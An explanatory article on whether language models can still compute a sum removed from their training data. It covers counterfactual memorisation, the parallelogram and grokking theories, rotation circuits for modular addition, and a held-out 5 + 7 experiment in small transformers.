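# Can a language model still do a sum that was removed from its training data? Addition facts, memorisation and distributed computation

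## What it means for a model to lose an addition fact

An addition fact is a particular sum and its answer, such as 5 + 7 = 12. Children learn a few dozen of these by heart and use them to work out larger sums. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also answer 5 + 7 correctly, but "5 + 7 = 12" is so common in ordinary text that a right answer says little about how the model got it. The model may be repeating a line from its training data, or it may be computing the answer in a way that would work even if nobody had ever written the line down. In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in language models, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) note that, for facts in general, a correct response does not show whether the model memorised the answer, reasoned its way to it or made it up and happened to be right.

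The obvious test is to take the line away and ask again. What happens then depends a good deal on what "take away" means.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) used to calculate an output from an input. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or short runs of digits. The network then predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. If the text contains "5 + 7 = 12", one of these adjustments makes "12" more likely after "5 + 7 =".

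Most training uses web pages and books, in a stage called pretraining. Hartmann and colleagues describe two further stages, one that uses written examples of prompts with good responses and one that rewards answers people rate highly. A sum can enter the training data at any stage. Dalton (2026) notes in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* that Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, had a significant amount of mathematics in every stage after pretraining. Removing a sum from the web pages alone would therefore not be enough.

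Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token enters as an embedding, a list of numbers that the network has learned for that token and that is the same wherever the token turns up. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the position after the equals sign can pick up that a 5, a plus and a 7 came before it. The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Both parts add their output to the running list, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out:

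*list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + MLP output*

After the last layer the network converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

An MLP consists of neurons, small units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass on a signal if the sum is high enough. *Understanding LLMs*, an introductory essay, describes MLP layers as memories that match a pattern and then raise the probability of the tokens that usually go with it. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, however, so "5 + 7" may not have a neuron of its own. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain this by superposition, in which a layer can hold more features than it has neurons because the features overlap, with some interference between them. They treat superposition as a working hypothesis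 that later research could overturn.

### Four ways to lose a sum

The cleanest case is a model that never trained on the sum. A researcher writes training data that leaves out 5 + 7 = 12 and trains a new network on it, which makes 5 + 7 a held-out sum. This tests whether the rest of the data is enough to get the answer. *Nothing from Something* (2026) describes a larger version, in which models trained on single-digit arithmetic without zeros and were then tested on problems with zeros. Some of those models had first trained on ordinary web text, either filtered or unfiltered, because prose also contains mathematical knowledge. The method gives full control over the data, but it usually means small networks and artificial text, and a large commercial model may not behave the same way.

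Retraining compares a model that had the sum in its training data with a second model trained on the same data without it. The difference between the two models measures what the sum contributed. Training a large model twice is very expensive, so Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) use a shortcut in *Rewriting History*. They go back to a saved copy from partway through training, edit the documents in the next stretch of data (for example, so that "France" and "Paris" no longer appear together) and rerun only that stretch. The model keeps anything it learned before the saved copy, so the method tests only what that stretch of training contributed. In their case studies, the links they edited were not the only cause of the behaviour.

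Unlearning and editing change the weights of a trained model, not its training data, so that it no longer gives the correct answer to a sum. This tests whether the sum can be removed and what else is lost with it. It is a poor test of whether the model needed the sum in its training data, because the model was trained with the sum present and may keep other things it learned from the sum.

Ablation means switching off parts of a trained network, such as particular neurons, to find out what it uses when it answers. If only 5 + 7 fails, those parts look specific to that sum, but if all addition fails, they were shared across sums. Such results can be hard to interpret, as Dalton's experiments with a related method show. Dalton trained simple classifiers that could identify the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column reaches ten, from Olmo 3's internal activity. Dalton then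 swapped in activity from a matching problem with the opposite carry. Across 64 pairs of problems, the main version of this swap never produced the full answer that a changed carry should give. The network may spread the carry over many places, or the swap may have been in the wrong place, and the experiment does not show which.

### Counterfactual memorisation

The big advantage of retraining is that it yields a number. Simpler measures only check whether a model can reproduce a line from its training data, and they give wrong results for common or predictable text. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Good morning", which such measures count as memorised even though a model could predict it from context just by having learned the language.

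Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed comparing two situations instead. His definition concerned the labels in a classification task, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried it over to text. For a training item *x*:

*mem(x) = P(right on x, trained with x) − P(right on x, trained without x)*

These are probabilities because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data can end in different models. Feldman suggests calling an item memorised when the score is above some fixed value such as 0.5. To estimate the scores, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of the documents. For any one document, then, about 100 models had trained on it and about 300 had not, and the same 400 models served for every document. (They scored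 the share of tokens a model predicted correctly, where Feldman's version scores right or wrong.)

Suppose a researcher trains 100 models on data that includes the capital of Burkina Faso, and another 100 on the same data with every mention of that capital removed. Suppose also that 95 models in the first group answer Ouagadougou, compared with 2 in the second. The score is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, so the answer is memorised. This is expected, because nothing else in the data would let a model infer the name.

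The same score can be calculated for 5 + 7, again with invented numbers. If 98 out of 100 models answer 12 when the sum is in their training data, and 91 out of 100 do when it isn't, the score is 0.98 − 0.91 = 0.07. Most models get the sum right without having seen it in training, so the answer counts as computed. If only 6 of the models trained without the sum had answered 12, the score would be 0.92 and the answer would count as memorised, like the name of a capital city.

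A low score can also mean that the models never learned the sum. Suppose 5 models get 5 + 7 right when it is in their training data and 4 when it is not. The score is 0.01, but this doesn't show that the models compute 5 + 7. Zhang and colleagues found low scores for their hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly. Models can also get a sum right by guessing. There are 100 sums of two single digits, and once 5 + 7 and 7 + 5 are removed, 5 of the remaining 98 have the answer 12. A model that produced each answer as often as it occurs in the data, whatever the question, would get 5 + 7 right about 5% of the time.

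The most serious problem is copies. Among documents with near-duplicates in one of the collections, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates. Documents with more copies tended to score lower because removing one copy leaves the others in. "Paris is a city in France" scores low for this reason, though nobody thinks a model computes it. Researchers sometimes leave related text in on purpose. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) removed only the exact passage they were testing and kept other uses of the same name, since they were interested in the passage and not the name. Leaving other copies of a sum in the training data would ruin the test, because the model could still memorise the sum from them.

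### Memorised or computed, local or distributed

A memorised answer is one the model gives only because that item was in its training data, while a computed answer comes from a process that also works on items it never trained on. Both kinds of answer can be local, meaning they depend on a few identifiable parts of the network, or distributed, meaning they depend on many parts that also do other jobs.

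In a card index with one card per sum, each answer is memorised and local. Removing the card for 5 + 7 removes that answer and leaves every other answer unchanged.

*Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a real system in which facts are both memorised and distributed. The system's memory adds several facts together into one list of 2,048 numbers, and subtracting exactly what one fact added erases that fact. In a test with five facts, accuracy on the erased fact fell from 82.5% to 4.3%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy on the other four was 84.1%. Erasing one fact while the others survive therefore does not show that the fact was stored in a place of its own.

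Addition in a pocket calculator is computed and local, because one small circuit does every sum and they all fail if it breaks. Addition in a network could instead be computed and distributed. Hundreds of neurons might each make certain answers slightly more likely, some favouring answers near 12 and others answers ending in 2. The same neurons would help with many other sums, including ones that were never in the training data, and losing any one neuron would hardly matter.

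Leaving a sum out of training helps test whether a model memorises the answer or computes it. Ablation addresses a different question, whether the memory or computation behind the answer is local or distributed, so neither experiment can replace the other.

### What else has to go

Deleting "5 + 7 = 12" leaves other statements of the same fact in the training data. A model that has learned from other sums that order does not matter can get the answer from 7 + 5 = 12. A model that connects digits with number words can get it from "five plus seven is twelve", and one that has learned that subtraction undoes addition can get it from 12 − 7 = 5 or 12 − 5 = 7. In each case the model would pass the test by rewording a stored fact, without doing the addition. Some models might not make these connections. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) discusses the "reversal curse", where a model answers a question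 correctly in one direction and fails when the same relation runs the other way. But nobody can know beforehand which models will fail, so a fair removal has to take out the restatements as well.

Experiments on ordinary text show that a model can sometimes complete a passage even when its training data contains no exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted exact matches from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to about 40% of the passages. The researchers searched the data for a sample of these and found near-copies of every one. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five tokens in a row with a target passage, the model completed only about 1%. Those passages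 were more often patterns that a model could continue by rule, such as counting in Roman numerals. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a different model, which completed 74.4% of test passages that had never appeared word for word in its training data.

Training data can also carry information about a fact after the sentences stating it are removed. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a model trained on English, continued its training on Persian text and tried to keep certain facts out of the Persian. Deleting every sentence that named both halves of a fact (Einstein and Princeton, for the place where he died) did not remove the signal. Their stricter method deleted every sentence that mentioned Einstein at all. The equivalent for 5 + 7 would be to delete every sum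 with a 5 or a 7 in it, which is 36 of the 100 single-digit sums. The model would then lose most of what it could learn about 5 and 7 from the data, which is much more than one addition fact.

A further difficulty is that facts can follow from other facts. In an example from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), Xavier is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, so under the paper's rules Wyatt is Camila's child. Deleting only that last fact achieves little, because it can be deduced from the other two. The paper counts a fact as deeply unlearned only when it can't be deduced from what is left. Arithmetic can hardly meet this standard. Anyone who knows that 5 + 6 = 11 or 4 + 7 = 11 can work out 5 + 7 by counting one further, so those facts would have to be deleted too, and the deletions would spread across the whole addition table.

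A reasonable way to remove 5 + 7 = 12 from the training data is to remove every statement that relates 5, 7 and 12 as a sum or a difference, in digits or in words, and keep the other sums, because the model would have to draw on those to compute the answer. This works best with small numbers. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) withheld 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5 together and used only the numbers 0 to 9 in their problems, so 12 − 7 could not come up. The rule is harder to apply to longer numbers. For example, 35 + 47 = 82 contains 5 + 7 in its last column, but 12 does not appear.

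How a fair removal should affect 5 + 7 depends on how models add, and there are three main views. The first is that the remaining sums determine the missing one, so a model that has learned the pattern of the table will still answer 12. The second is that models store sums as separate answers, so removing one leaves the model without that answer. The third is that models combine partial rules with reused lookups, such as "ends in 5 plus ends in 7 gives an answer ending in 2", so a model can still answer 5 + 7 if it has learned the pieces from other sums.

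## The view that the remaining sums determine the missing one

In a printed addition table, the row for 5 runs 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14. If someone rubs out the 12, a reader can restore it without adding 5 and 7, because it must fall between 11 and 13. On the first view, a neural network can do something similar. The other sums contain the information in 5 + 7 = 12, so removing that sum from the training data takes away almost nothing the network needs.

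### The addition table as a matrix

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and its rank is the smallest number of rows from which all its rows can be built by scaling and adding. A grid of random numbers usually has the highest rank its size allows. The addition table needs only two rows, the row 0, 1, 2, ... 9 and a row of ten ones. The row for 5, for example, is the first of these plus five times the second, and every other row can be built the same way. The table therefore has rank 2, as would an addition table that ran to a million.

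Any two rows of the table differ by the same amount in every column, so three corners of a rectangle fix the fourth. If M(5, 7) stands for the cell in row 5 and column 7, then:

*M(5, 7) = M(5, 6) + M(4, 7) − M(4, 6) = 11 + 11 − 10 = 12*

The single-digit table has 81 rectangles with 5 + 7 at one corner, and removing the reversed pair 7 + 5 as well leaves 80 of them usable. Far fewer than the 99 remaining cells are needed, because the 19 cells in the row and column for 0 determine the other 81. In a table for the numbers 0 to 99, the row and column for 0 contain 199 of the 10,000 cells, or about 2%. More cells are needed if they are picked at random, because a row with no known cell cannot be filled in.

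Lee, Lee and colleagues pointed out in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) that learning addition from examples amounts to matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table's missing entries from the known ones. They gave the same randomly chosen cells of the two-digit addition table to a simple completion algorithm and, as written sums, to NanoGPT, a small transformer with about 10.6 million weights. Both began to succeed almost without error when given about 1,500 of the 10,000 cells, or 15%. Reversed pairs can't explain the transformer's result, because only about 15% of the held-out sums then had their reversed pair (58 + 27 for 27 + 58) in the training data.

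The match is suggestive, but two methods can need similar amounts of data for different reasons. The transformer could also add numbers that never appeared in its training data, which matrix completion cannot do. The paper's appendix also contains a slip. Its completion rule multiplies and divides the corners of a rectangle, which works for tables of rank 1 but would give 11 × 11 ÷ 10 = 12.1 for 5 + 7. The slip probably does not affect the threshold, because how much of the table the algorithm can reach depends on which cells are known, and the correct rule would reach the same cells.

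The argument has a bigger gap, because the other 99 sums determine the missing one only if we assume that the table is simple. Writing 13 in the empty cell contradicts none of the other sums and only raises the table's rank to 3. A completion algorithm rules out 13 because its designers built it to look for a low rank, but nobody builds that instruction into a language model. The view holds only if something in the training biases the network toward the simple table.

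### The parallelogram theory

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, offer an explanation of how this could happen, using a toy model. The model has an embedding for each number, adds the two embeddings together and passes the total to a decoder, a small MLP that turns it into an answer:

*(a, b) → Dec(Ea + Eb)*

Training adjusts both the embeddings and the decoder. In the version that the theory mainly uses, each answer is a fixed random list of numbers, so nothing in the target for 12 indicates that it belongs between 11 and 13. The order of the two numbers doesn't affect the total, so 5 + 7 and 7 + 5 are a single item, and holding out one also holds out the other. Ten digits give 55 such items.

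The theory assumes that an ideal version of this model has zero training loss, meaning that it gives exactly the right output for every sum in its training data. It also assumes that the model's decoder is injective, meaning that two different totals never produce the same output.

Liu and colleagues prove from these assumptions, in their Proposition 2, that if the training data contains two sums with the same answer, i + j = m + n, then Ei + Ej = Em + En. Both embedding totals must decode to the same answer, because the model fits its training data. An injective decoder cannot turn two different totals into one answer, so the totals must be equal. The four embeddings then sit at the corners of a parallelogram, which gives the theory its name.

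Suppose the training data has every single-digit sum except 5 + 7. The model can still reach the answer as follows:

1. Both 5 + 6 and 4 + 7 equal 11, so E5 + E6 = E4 + E7. Rearranged, this is E5 − E4 = E7 − E6.
2. Both 7 + 7 and 6 + 8 equal 14, so E7 + E7 = E6 + E8. Rearranged, this is E7 − E6 = E8 − E7.
3. Together these give E5 − E4 = E8 − E7, and therefore E5 + E7 = E4 + E8.
4. The sum 4 + 8 = 12 is in the training data, so the decoder turns E4 + E8 into 12. The total for 5 + 7 is the same list of numbers, so the decoder turns that into 12 too.

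None of the five sums in this derivation pairs 5 with 7. The embeddings give the decoder the same input for the held-out sum as for a sum in the training data. By the definition used earlier, the answer is computed, even though the decoder could be just a stored list of 19 totals and their answers.

With enough equations of this kind, every step from one number's embedding to the next must be the same, so the embeddings lie evenly spaced on a straight line. For example, if the embedding of 0 were 2 and each step were 3, the embeddings of 5 and 7 would be 17 and 23, which total 40. The embeddings of 4 and 8 would be 14 and 26, which also total 40.

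Liu and colleagues found such layouts in trained networks. In one illustration with the numbers 0 to 10, a network got all its training sums right but only about 10% of the held-out ones, and its embeddings formed none of the possible parallelograms. A second network formed about 60% of them and got about 90% of the held-out sums right, so a network can do well without a perfect line.

### How much coverage the theory needs

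Ten digits have ten positions to determine. A straight line leaves two free choices, where it starts and how long each step is, so the training data has to supply eight independent equations. These equations come from pairs of sums with the same answer, and small training sets often have too few such pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set forces the digits onto a line, and found that it rises sharply when the set contains about 40% of the sums, or 22 of 55. The networks they trained showed a similar change near 40%, and above that point, networks given more data arranged their embeddings faster.

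Losing 5 + 7 leaves 54 of 55 sums, a coverage of 0.98. On this theory the loss should hardly matter.

The theory has exceptions, because a model can learn where a total lies without learning its answer. Liu and colleagues work through a case with the numbers 0 to 5, in which 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 are enough to determine the line. (The paper counts eight sums, but it lists 2 + 4 twice.) These seven sums have only three different answers, 2, 4 and 6. A model trained only on them would place 2 + 3 correctly but could not answer it, because none of its training examples had the answer 5.

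The same thing happens at the edges of the ten-digit table. The answers 0, 1, 17 and 18 each have only one unordered pair: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 8 + 9 and 9 + 9. Holding out 8 + 9 removes the only example with the answer 17, so the theory predicts that the toy model will fail on it, however well it has arranged its embeddings. If 5 + 7 is held out instead, 3 + 9, 4 + 8 and 6 + 6 still give examples with the answer 12, so the theory predicts that the model will still get 5 + 7 right. These predictions apply less clearly to a language model, which may have learned 17 from other text or may write it as the two digits 1 and 7.

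### Grokking

A network may take a long time to reach a layout that works for held-out sums. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on incomplete tables of operations, such as addition and division, in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each number was an abstract symbol with no digits, so a network could learn about it only from the equations in which it appeared. They compare filling in the missing entries to solving a sudoku.

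In their best-known example, a network trained on half of the division table for 97 numbers got nearly all its training items right in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half barely moved until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed success grokking. Grokking matters for any removal test because a researcher who stopped that run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

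The delay depends strongly on how much of the table the network is trained on. For a table of permutations (ways of reordering five objects), Power and colleagues found that when a network had 25% to 30% of the table, each further 1% cut in the data raised the median time to success by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and held-out items rose closer together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the addition table for 97 numbers because networks trained on larger shares generalised without the usual delay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula in which the time to grok falls with roughly the square of the amount of data, so doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter. Doubling the size of the model cuts it by only about 17%.

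A table with one sum missing has much higher coverage than the tables that produce long delays. But high coverage does not always lead to generalisation. When Power and colleagues trained networks on the operation x³ + xy² + y on 97 numbers, the networks memorised their training items but did not generalise within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. That table follows a rule as exactly as the addition table does, so the existence of a rule does not guarantee that a network will learn it.

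### Addition as rotation

Researchers have looked inside a network trained on addition and seen what it learned. Modular addition is easiest to picture as moving round a clock face. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses a clock with seven hours, where 2 + 4 means starting at 2 and moving round four places to 6. This rule covers 2 + 4 even though a stored list of the other sums would not include it.

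Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a more elaborate form of this method in a one-layer transformer trained to add on a clock with 113 places (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs, and it eventually got nearly all of the rest right. Only about 30% of the held-out sums would have had their reversed pair in the training data, so swapping the order can't explain most of its success.

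The network turns each number into an angle. It does this at several frequencies at once, where frequency *k* means that counting through all 113 numbers takes *k* full turns of the circle. The embedding of a number holds the sine and cosine of its angle at each frequency. Attention and the MLP then combine the angles of the two numbers with a standard identity from trigonometry, here with *w* for the turn per unit:

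*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

The last step compares the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer *c*. Each answer gets the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct sum.

Take 5 + 7 at frequency 14, where each unit turns the circle by 44.6 degrees. The number 5 sits at 223.0 degrees and 7 at 312.2 degrees. Together they make 535.2 degrees, or 175.2 degrees after a full turn, which is exactly where 12 sits. But 20 is only about 3 degrees away, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees come very close to a complete circle. One frequency would therefore leave the network with almost nothing to choose between 12 and 20. The network gets round this by adding the scores from five frequencies. If all five counted equally, the scores would be:

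| Frequency | Turn per unit | Score for 12 | Score for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6° | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 111.5° | 1.000 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 130.6° | 1.000 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 133.8° | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 165.7° | 1.000 | −0.418 |
| Total | | 5.000 | 1.395 |

Only the correct answer gets the maximum score of 5. The network needs the angle of 5 and the angle of 7, but nothing specific to the pair, and it can learn each angle from any sums that include that number.

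Such patterns in a network's weights could be a by-product with no effect on its answers, so Nanda and colleagues tested them by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions clearly worse, and removing all five reduced it to guessing. Removing everything except the five improved its predictions slightly. They also found that 433 of the 512 MLP neurons mostly followed a single frequency. The 44 neurons for frequency 14, for instance, contribute to sums throughout the table.

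They then used these tests to follow the network through training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the rotation method took shape and the network's answers to its training sums came to depend on it, although accuracy on held-out sums was still low. From then until about 14,000 passes, the memorised part faded and held-out accuracy rose sharply. By the end, the network was computing even the sums it had once memorised, so it hardly mattered whether a particular sum had been in the training data.

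Weight decay, a common training setting that pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at every step, seems to drive the change. Training has to keep rebuilding any solution that needs large weights, and memorising thousands of separate sums takes more weight than learning one method that covers them all. Without weight decay or some similar restraint, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok. This pressure towards smaller weights would explain why a network learns the simple table, which the algebra alone does not explain.

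Networks also find methods other than rotation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers got qualitatively different mechanisms on the same task by changing the training settings, and that simple one-layer MLPs used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than transformers did. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how circular layouts also arise in two-layer networks without attention. These differences matter little for a held-out sum as long as the method applies to numbers in general. It is less clear how far the result carries over to language models, which learn ordinary addition from text along with everything else.

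### When a network needs a constant fraction of the table

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) asked in *Why Do You Grok?* why networks memorise modular addition first, and their answer sets bounds on how much data the task takes. Early in training, when the weights have barely moved, a network behaves approximately like a kernel method, which answers a new question by comparing it with training questions, using a measure of similarity fixed before training.

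For abstract symbols, that measure treats all numbers alike, so 5 is no closer to 6 than to 90. The real addition table is therefore exactly as hard to learn as the same table with all its labels shuffled, and no method can fill in every shuffled table from a few examples. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a kernel method of this kind needs at least a constant fraction of all possible pairs for a small error, however large the table is. They also proved that a wide enough network can fit all its training items in this early stage. Such a network can therefore answer its training sums correctly but few others.

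Later in training, a network can develop its own measure of similarity, and it then needs fewer training pairs. For a clock with *p* places, Mohamadi and colleagues showed that two-layer networks which fit their training data while keeping their weights small need only about *p*^(5/3) of the *p*² pairs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is 21% of the table for *p* = 113 and 10% for *p* = 1,009, so the share shrinks as the table grows. Tian (2025) analysed a similar network by a different route in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* and found that roughly *p* log *p* pairs are enough to keep the features that generalise stable. With too little data, the network settles on features that only memorise.

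The lower limit for kernel methods applies to squared error, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. A network can have a large squared error and still rank the correct answer first every time, so the limit does not rule out perfect accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues expect a similar limit to hold for accuracy, but they do not prove it.

These theorems also deal with error averaged over the whole table, so they give very little information about a single missing sum. A network that memorised 99 of the 100 single-digit sums and got 5 + 7 wrong would have an average error of only 1%. To rule that network out, a theorem would have to guarantee an error below 1%. Putting *p* = 10 and 99 training pairs into Mohamadi and colleagues' formula gives about 68%, before any constants. The case for 5 + 7 therefore rests on the parallelogram argument and on what researchers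 have found inside trained networks.

### Where the assumptions fail

The parallelogram argument depends on two assumptions, and a flexible decoder can break the second. Suppose the embeddings of the digits are scattered at random, so that the totals for 5 + 6 and 4 + 7 land in different places. A decoder with enough capacity can learn to map both places to 11. It then fits the training data perfectly, but nothing makes the two totals coincide, so no parallelogram forms and the total for 5 + 7 lands somewhere the decoder was never trained on.

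A model can still generalise when its decoder breaks the assumption. Liu and colleagues note that embeddings can form a line in one dimension and be disordered in all the others, and the model will generalise if its decoder ignores the disorder. On a clock-like layout, a decoder can treat all the points in one slice of the circle as the same answer. Generalisation depends on whether the decoder treats different totals as equal in a way that carries over to new sums.

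In practice, Liu and colleagues found that trained models were usually "far from being ideal". In a small case with the numbers 0 to 3, they gave networks six of the ten possible sums, which is enough to determine the whole line. Depending on the training settings and the random starting point, some networks learned the line, while others satisfied only some of the equations or none. Networks did better when their embeddings learned faster than their decoder, because the embeddings could then move into place before the decoder adapted to a bad layout.

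The same competition helps explain the four outcomes, or phases, that Liu and colleagues distinguish. In comprehension, a network learns training and held-out items at nearly the same time. In grokking, it learns the held-out items much later. In memorisation, it gets more than 90% of its training items right within 100,000 steps but does not reach that level on held-out items, and in confusion it does not reach that level on either. A fast-learning decoder combined with slow-learning embeddings led to memorisation. Weight decay could help by restraining the decoder, but too much led to confusion.

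Other researchers describe a similar race. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how long small transformers take to memorise a modular table and how long they take to generalise, and found that consistent grokking begins at about the model size at which the two times are equal. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* places more emphasis on regularisation, which includes restraints such as weight decay. Its networks did not generalise when weight decay was below a certain strength. The paper says this holds however long training lasts, but it counted any run that had not grokked after 150,000 steps as a failure, and Power and colleagues' example took several times longer than that.

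For a single missing sum, the evidence hardest to reconcile with this view comes from Liu and colleagues' mapping of these phases for ordinary addition. They trained networks on 45 of the 55 sums and held out ten, a coverage of 0.82 and about twice the critical value. The model was built to add embeddings, so it only had to arrange the digits and label the totals. Under many settings the networks succeeded on the held-out sums, which shows that the training data held enough information. Under other settings, networks trained on the same share of the table learned their training sums but failed on the held-out ones.

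## The view that models store sums as separate answers

The networks that failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment had learned every sum in their training data. On the storage view, their failure is expected, because a network stores a separate answer for each sum it was trained on and so has no answer for any other sum.

### Why storage is cheap

A single-digit sum has 19 possible answers, from 0 to 18, so storing one answer takes about 4.25 bits and storing all 100 takes about 425. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of transformers by training them on random strings, which have no pattern and so can only be memorised. GPT-style models held about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the whole addition table would fit in about 118 weights. A network with 10.6 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards, would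 need about 0.001% of its capacity to store the table.

Training also does little to make a network learn more than the separate answers in its data. If 5 + 7 is missing from the data, a network that would answer 11 has the same training loss as one that would answer 12.

Weight decay could affect whether a model memorises sums or learns a general method, because it favours whichever solution works with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that general methods tend to have this advantage only when there is a lot of data. Memorising requires larger weights with every extra item, while a general method requires the same weights however many items it covers, so memorising has the advantage below some critical amount of data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, looked for this threshold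 in addition on a clock with 113 places. A transformer that used 64 numbers to represent each token needed about 3,000 of the 12,769 pairs to do almost perfectly on the rest, and one that used 32 needed about 4,000. With only 2,600 pairs, the smaller network learned its training sums and got practically none of the others right. These thresholds may not apply to ordinary single-digit addition, but with only 100 sums in the table, learning a rule would do very little to reduce the weights needed.

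A rule can take even less space than a stored table, however. Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. The smallest trained entry has 62 weights, counting shared weights once, and got all of its test problems right. That is about half the number needed to store the single-digit table at Morris and colleagues' rate. The entrants designed their networks for addition, for instance by forcing the digit embeddings to lie on an arc of a circle, so an ordinary network may never learn such a solution. Still, the small amount of space needed to store the sums can't by itself settle whether models store them.

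### Barron and White's experiment

The most direct evidence for storage comes from Barron and White, who withheld this sum. They wrote out every addition and subtraction problem with two single-digit numbers, 200 in all, and removed 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. They trained four transformers, which read one character at a time, from scratch on the other 196. Training lasted 30,000 steps, each covering about half of the data, or roughly 15,000 passes in total.

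Three of the networks had a single layer and differed only in the length of their embeddings, which was 14, 28 or 56 numbers. Barron and White found the smallest size by starting at a length of 1 and increasing it until a network could do basic arithmetic. The fourth network had six layers and embeddings of 384 numbers. Every 250 steps, they tested each network on all 200 problems, with ten attempts at each problem because the networks picked their answers partly at random.

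They also trained the networks on 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y", first alone and then mixed with the arithmetic. The table gives the results for arithmetic alone and for the mixture.

| Weights | 5-and-7 problems right, arithmetic alone | All addition, arithmetic alone | 5-and-7 problems right, mixture | All addition, mixture | Capitals, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 31.2% | 2.0% |
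| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 98% | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 98% | 100% |

(The weight counts are for arithmetic alone. The mixture uses more characters, which adds a little to each network.)

A score of 98% means that a network got every addition problem right except 5 + 7 and 7 + 5. The subtraction results showed the same pattern. The network with 5,260 weights got a couple of the held-out additions right early on, but got them wrong after about 5,000 steps. Since the three larger networks correctly answered everything they had trained on, they would almost certainly have answered 5 + 7 correctly if it had been in their training data. The counterfactual memorisation score for 5 + 7 would then be close to 1, as it is for the name of a capital city.

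Barron and White attribute the pattern to capacity. They argue that the smallest network cannot store 196 answers and so has to find the regularity, while the larger ones have room to store everything. But by a rough count, the answers take about 830 bits, and at 3.6 bits per weight the smallest network could hold about 5,300 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured a much lower rate for its own transformers, 0.785 bits per weight, but even at that rate the smallest network could hold about 1,150 bits.

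How quickly a network can memorise may matter more than how much it can store. The same paper found that the time a network takes to memorise random answers grows exponentially with the share of its capacity that they fill. Its fitted curve would give about 110 passes for Barron and White's network with 5,260 weights and almost 40,000 for the smallest, which trained for only about 15,000. The second figure is far outside the range of the data used to fit the curve, so only its direction is reliable, but it suggests that the smallest network learned the pattern because memorising was too slow, not because it was impossible. Small networks in that paper also generalised immediately when they had enough capacity to memorise.

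### Weak points in the design

Barron and White fixed the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, and report one run for each network in each condition. One run is very little evidence for a task where the starting point can decide the outcome, as it did in Liu and colleagues' small case. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* used ten seeds for every setting.

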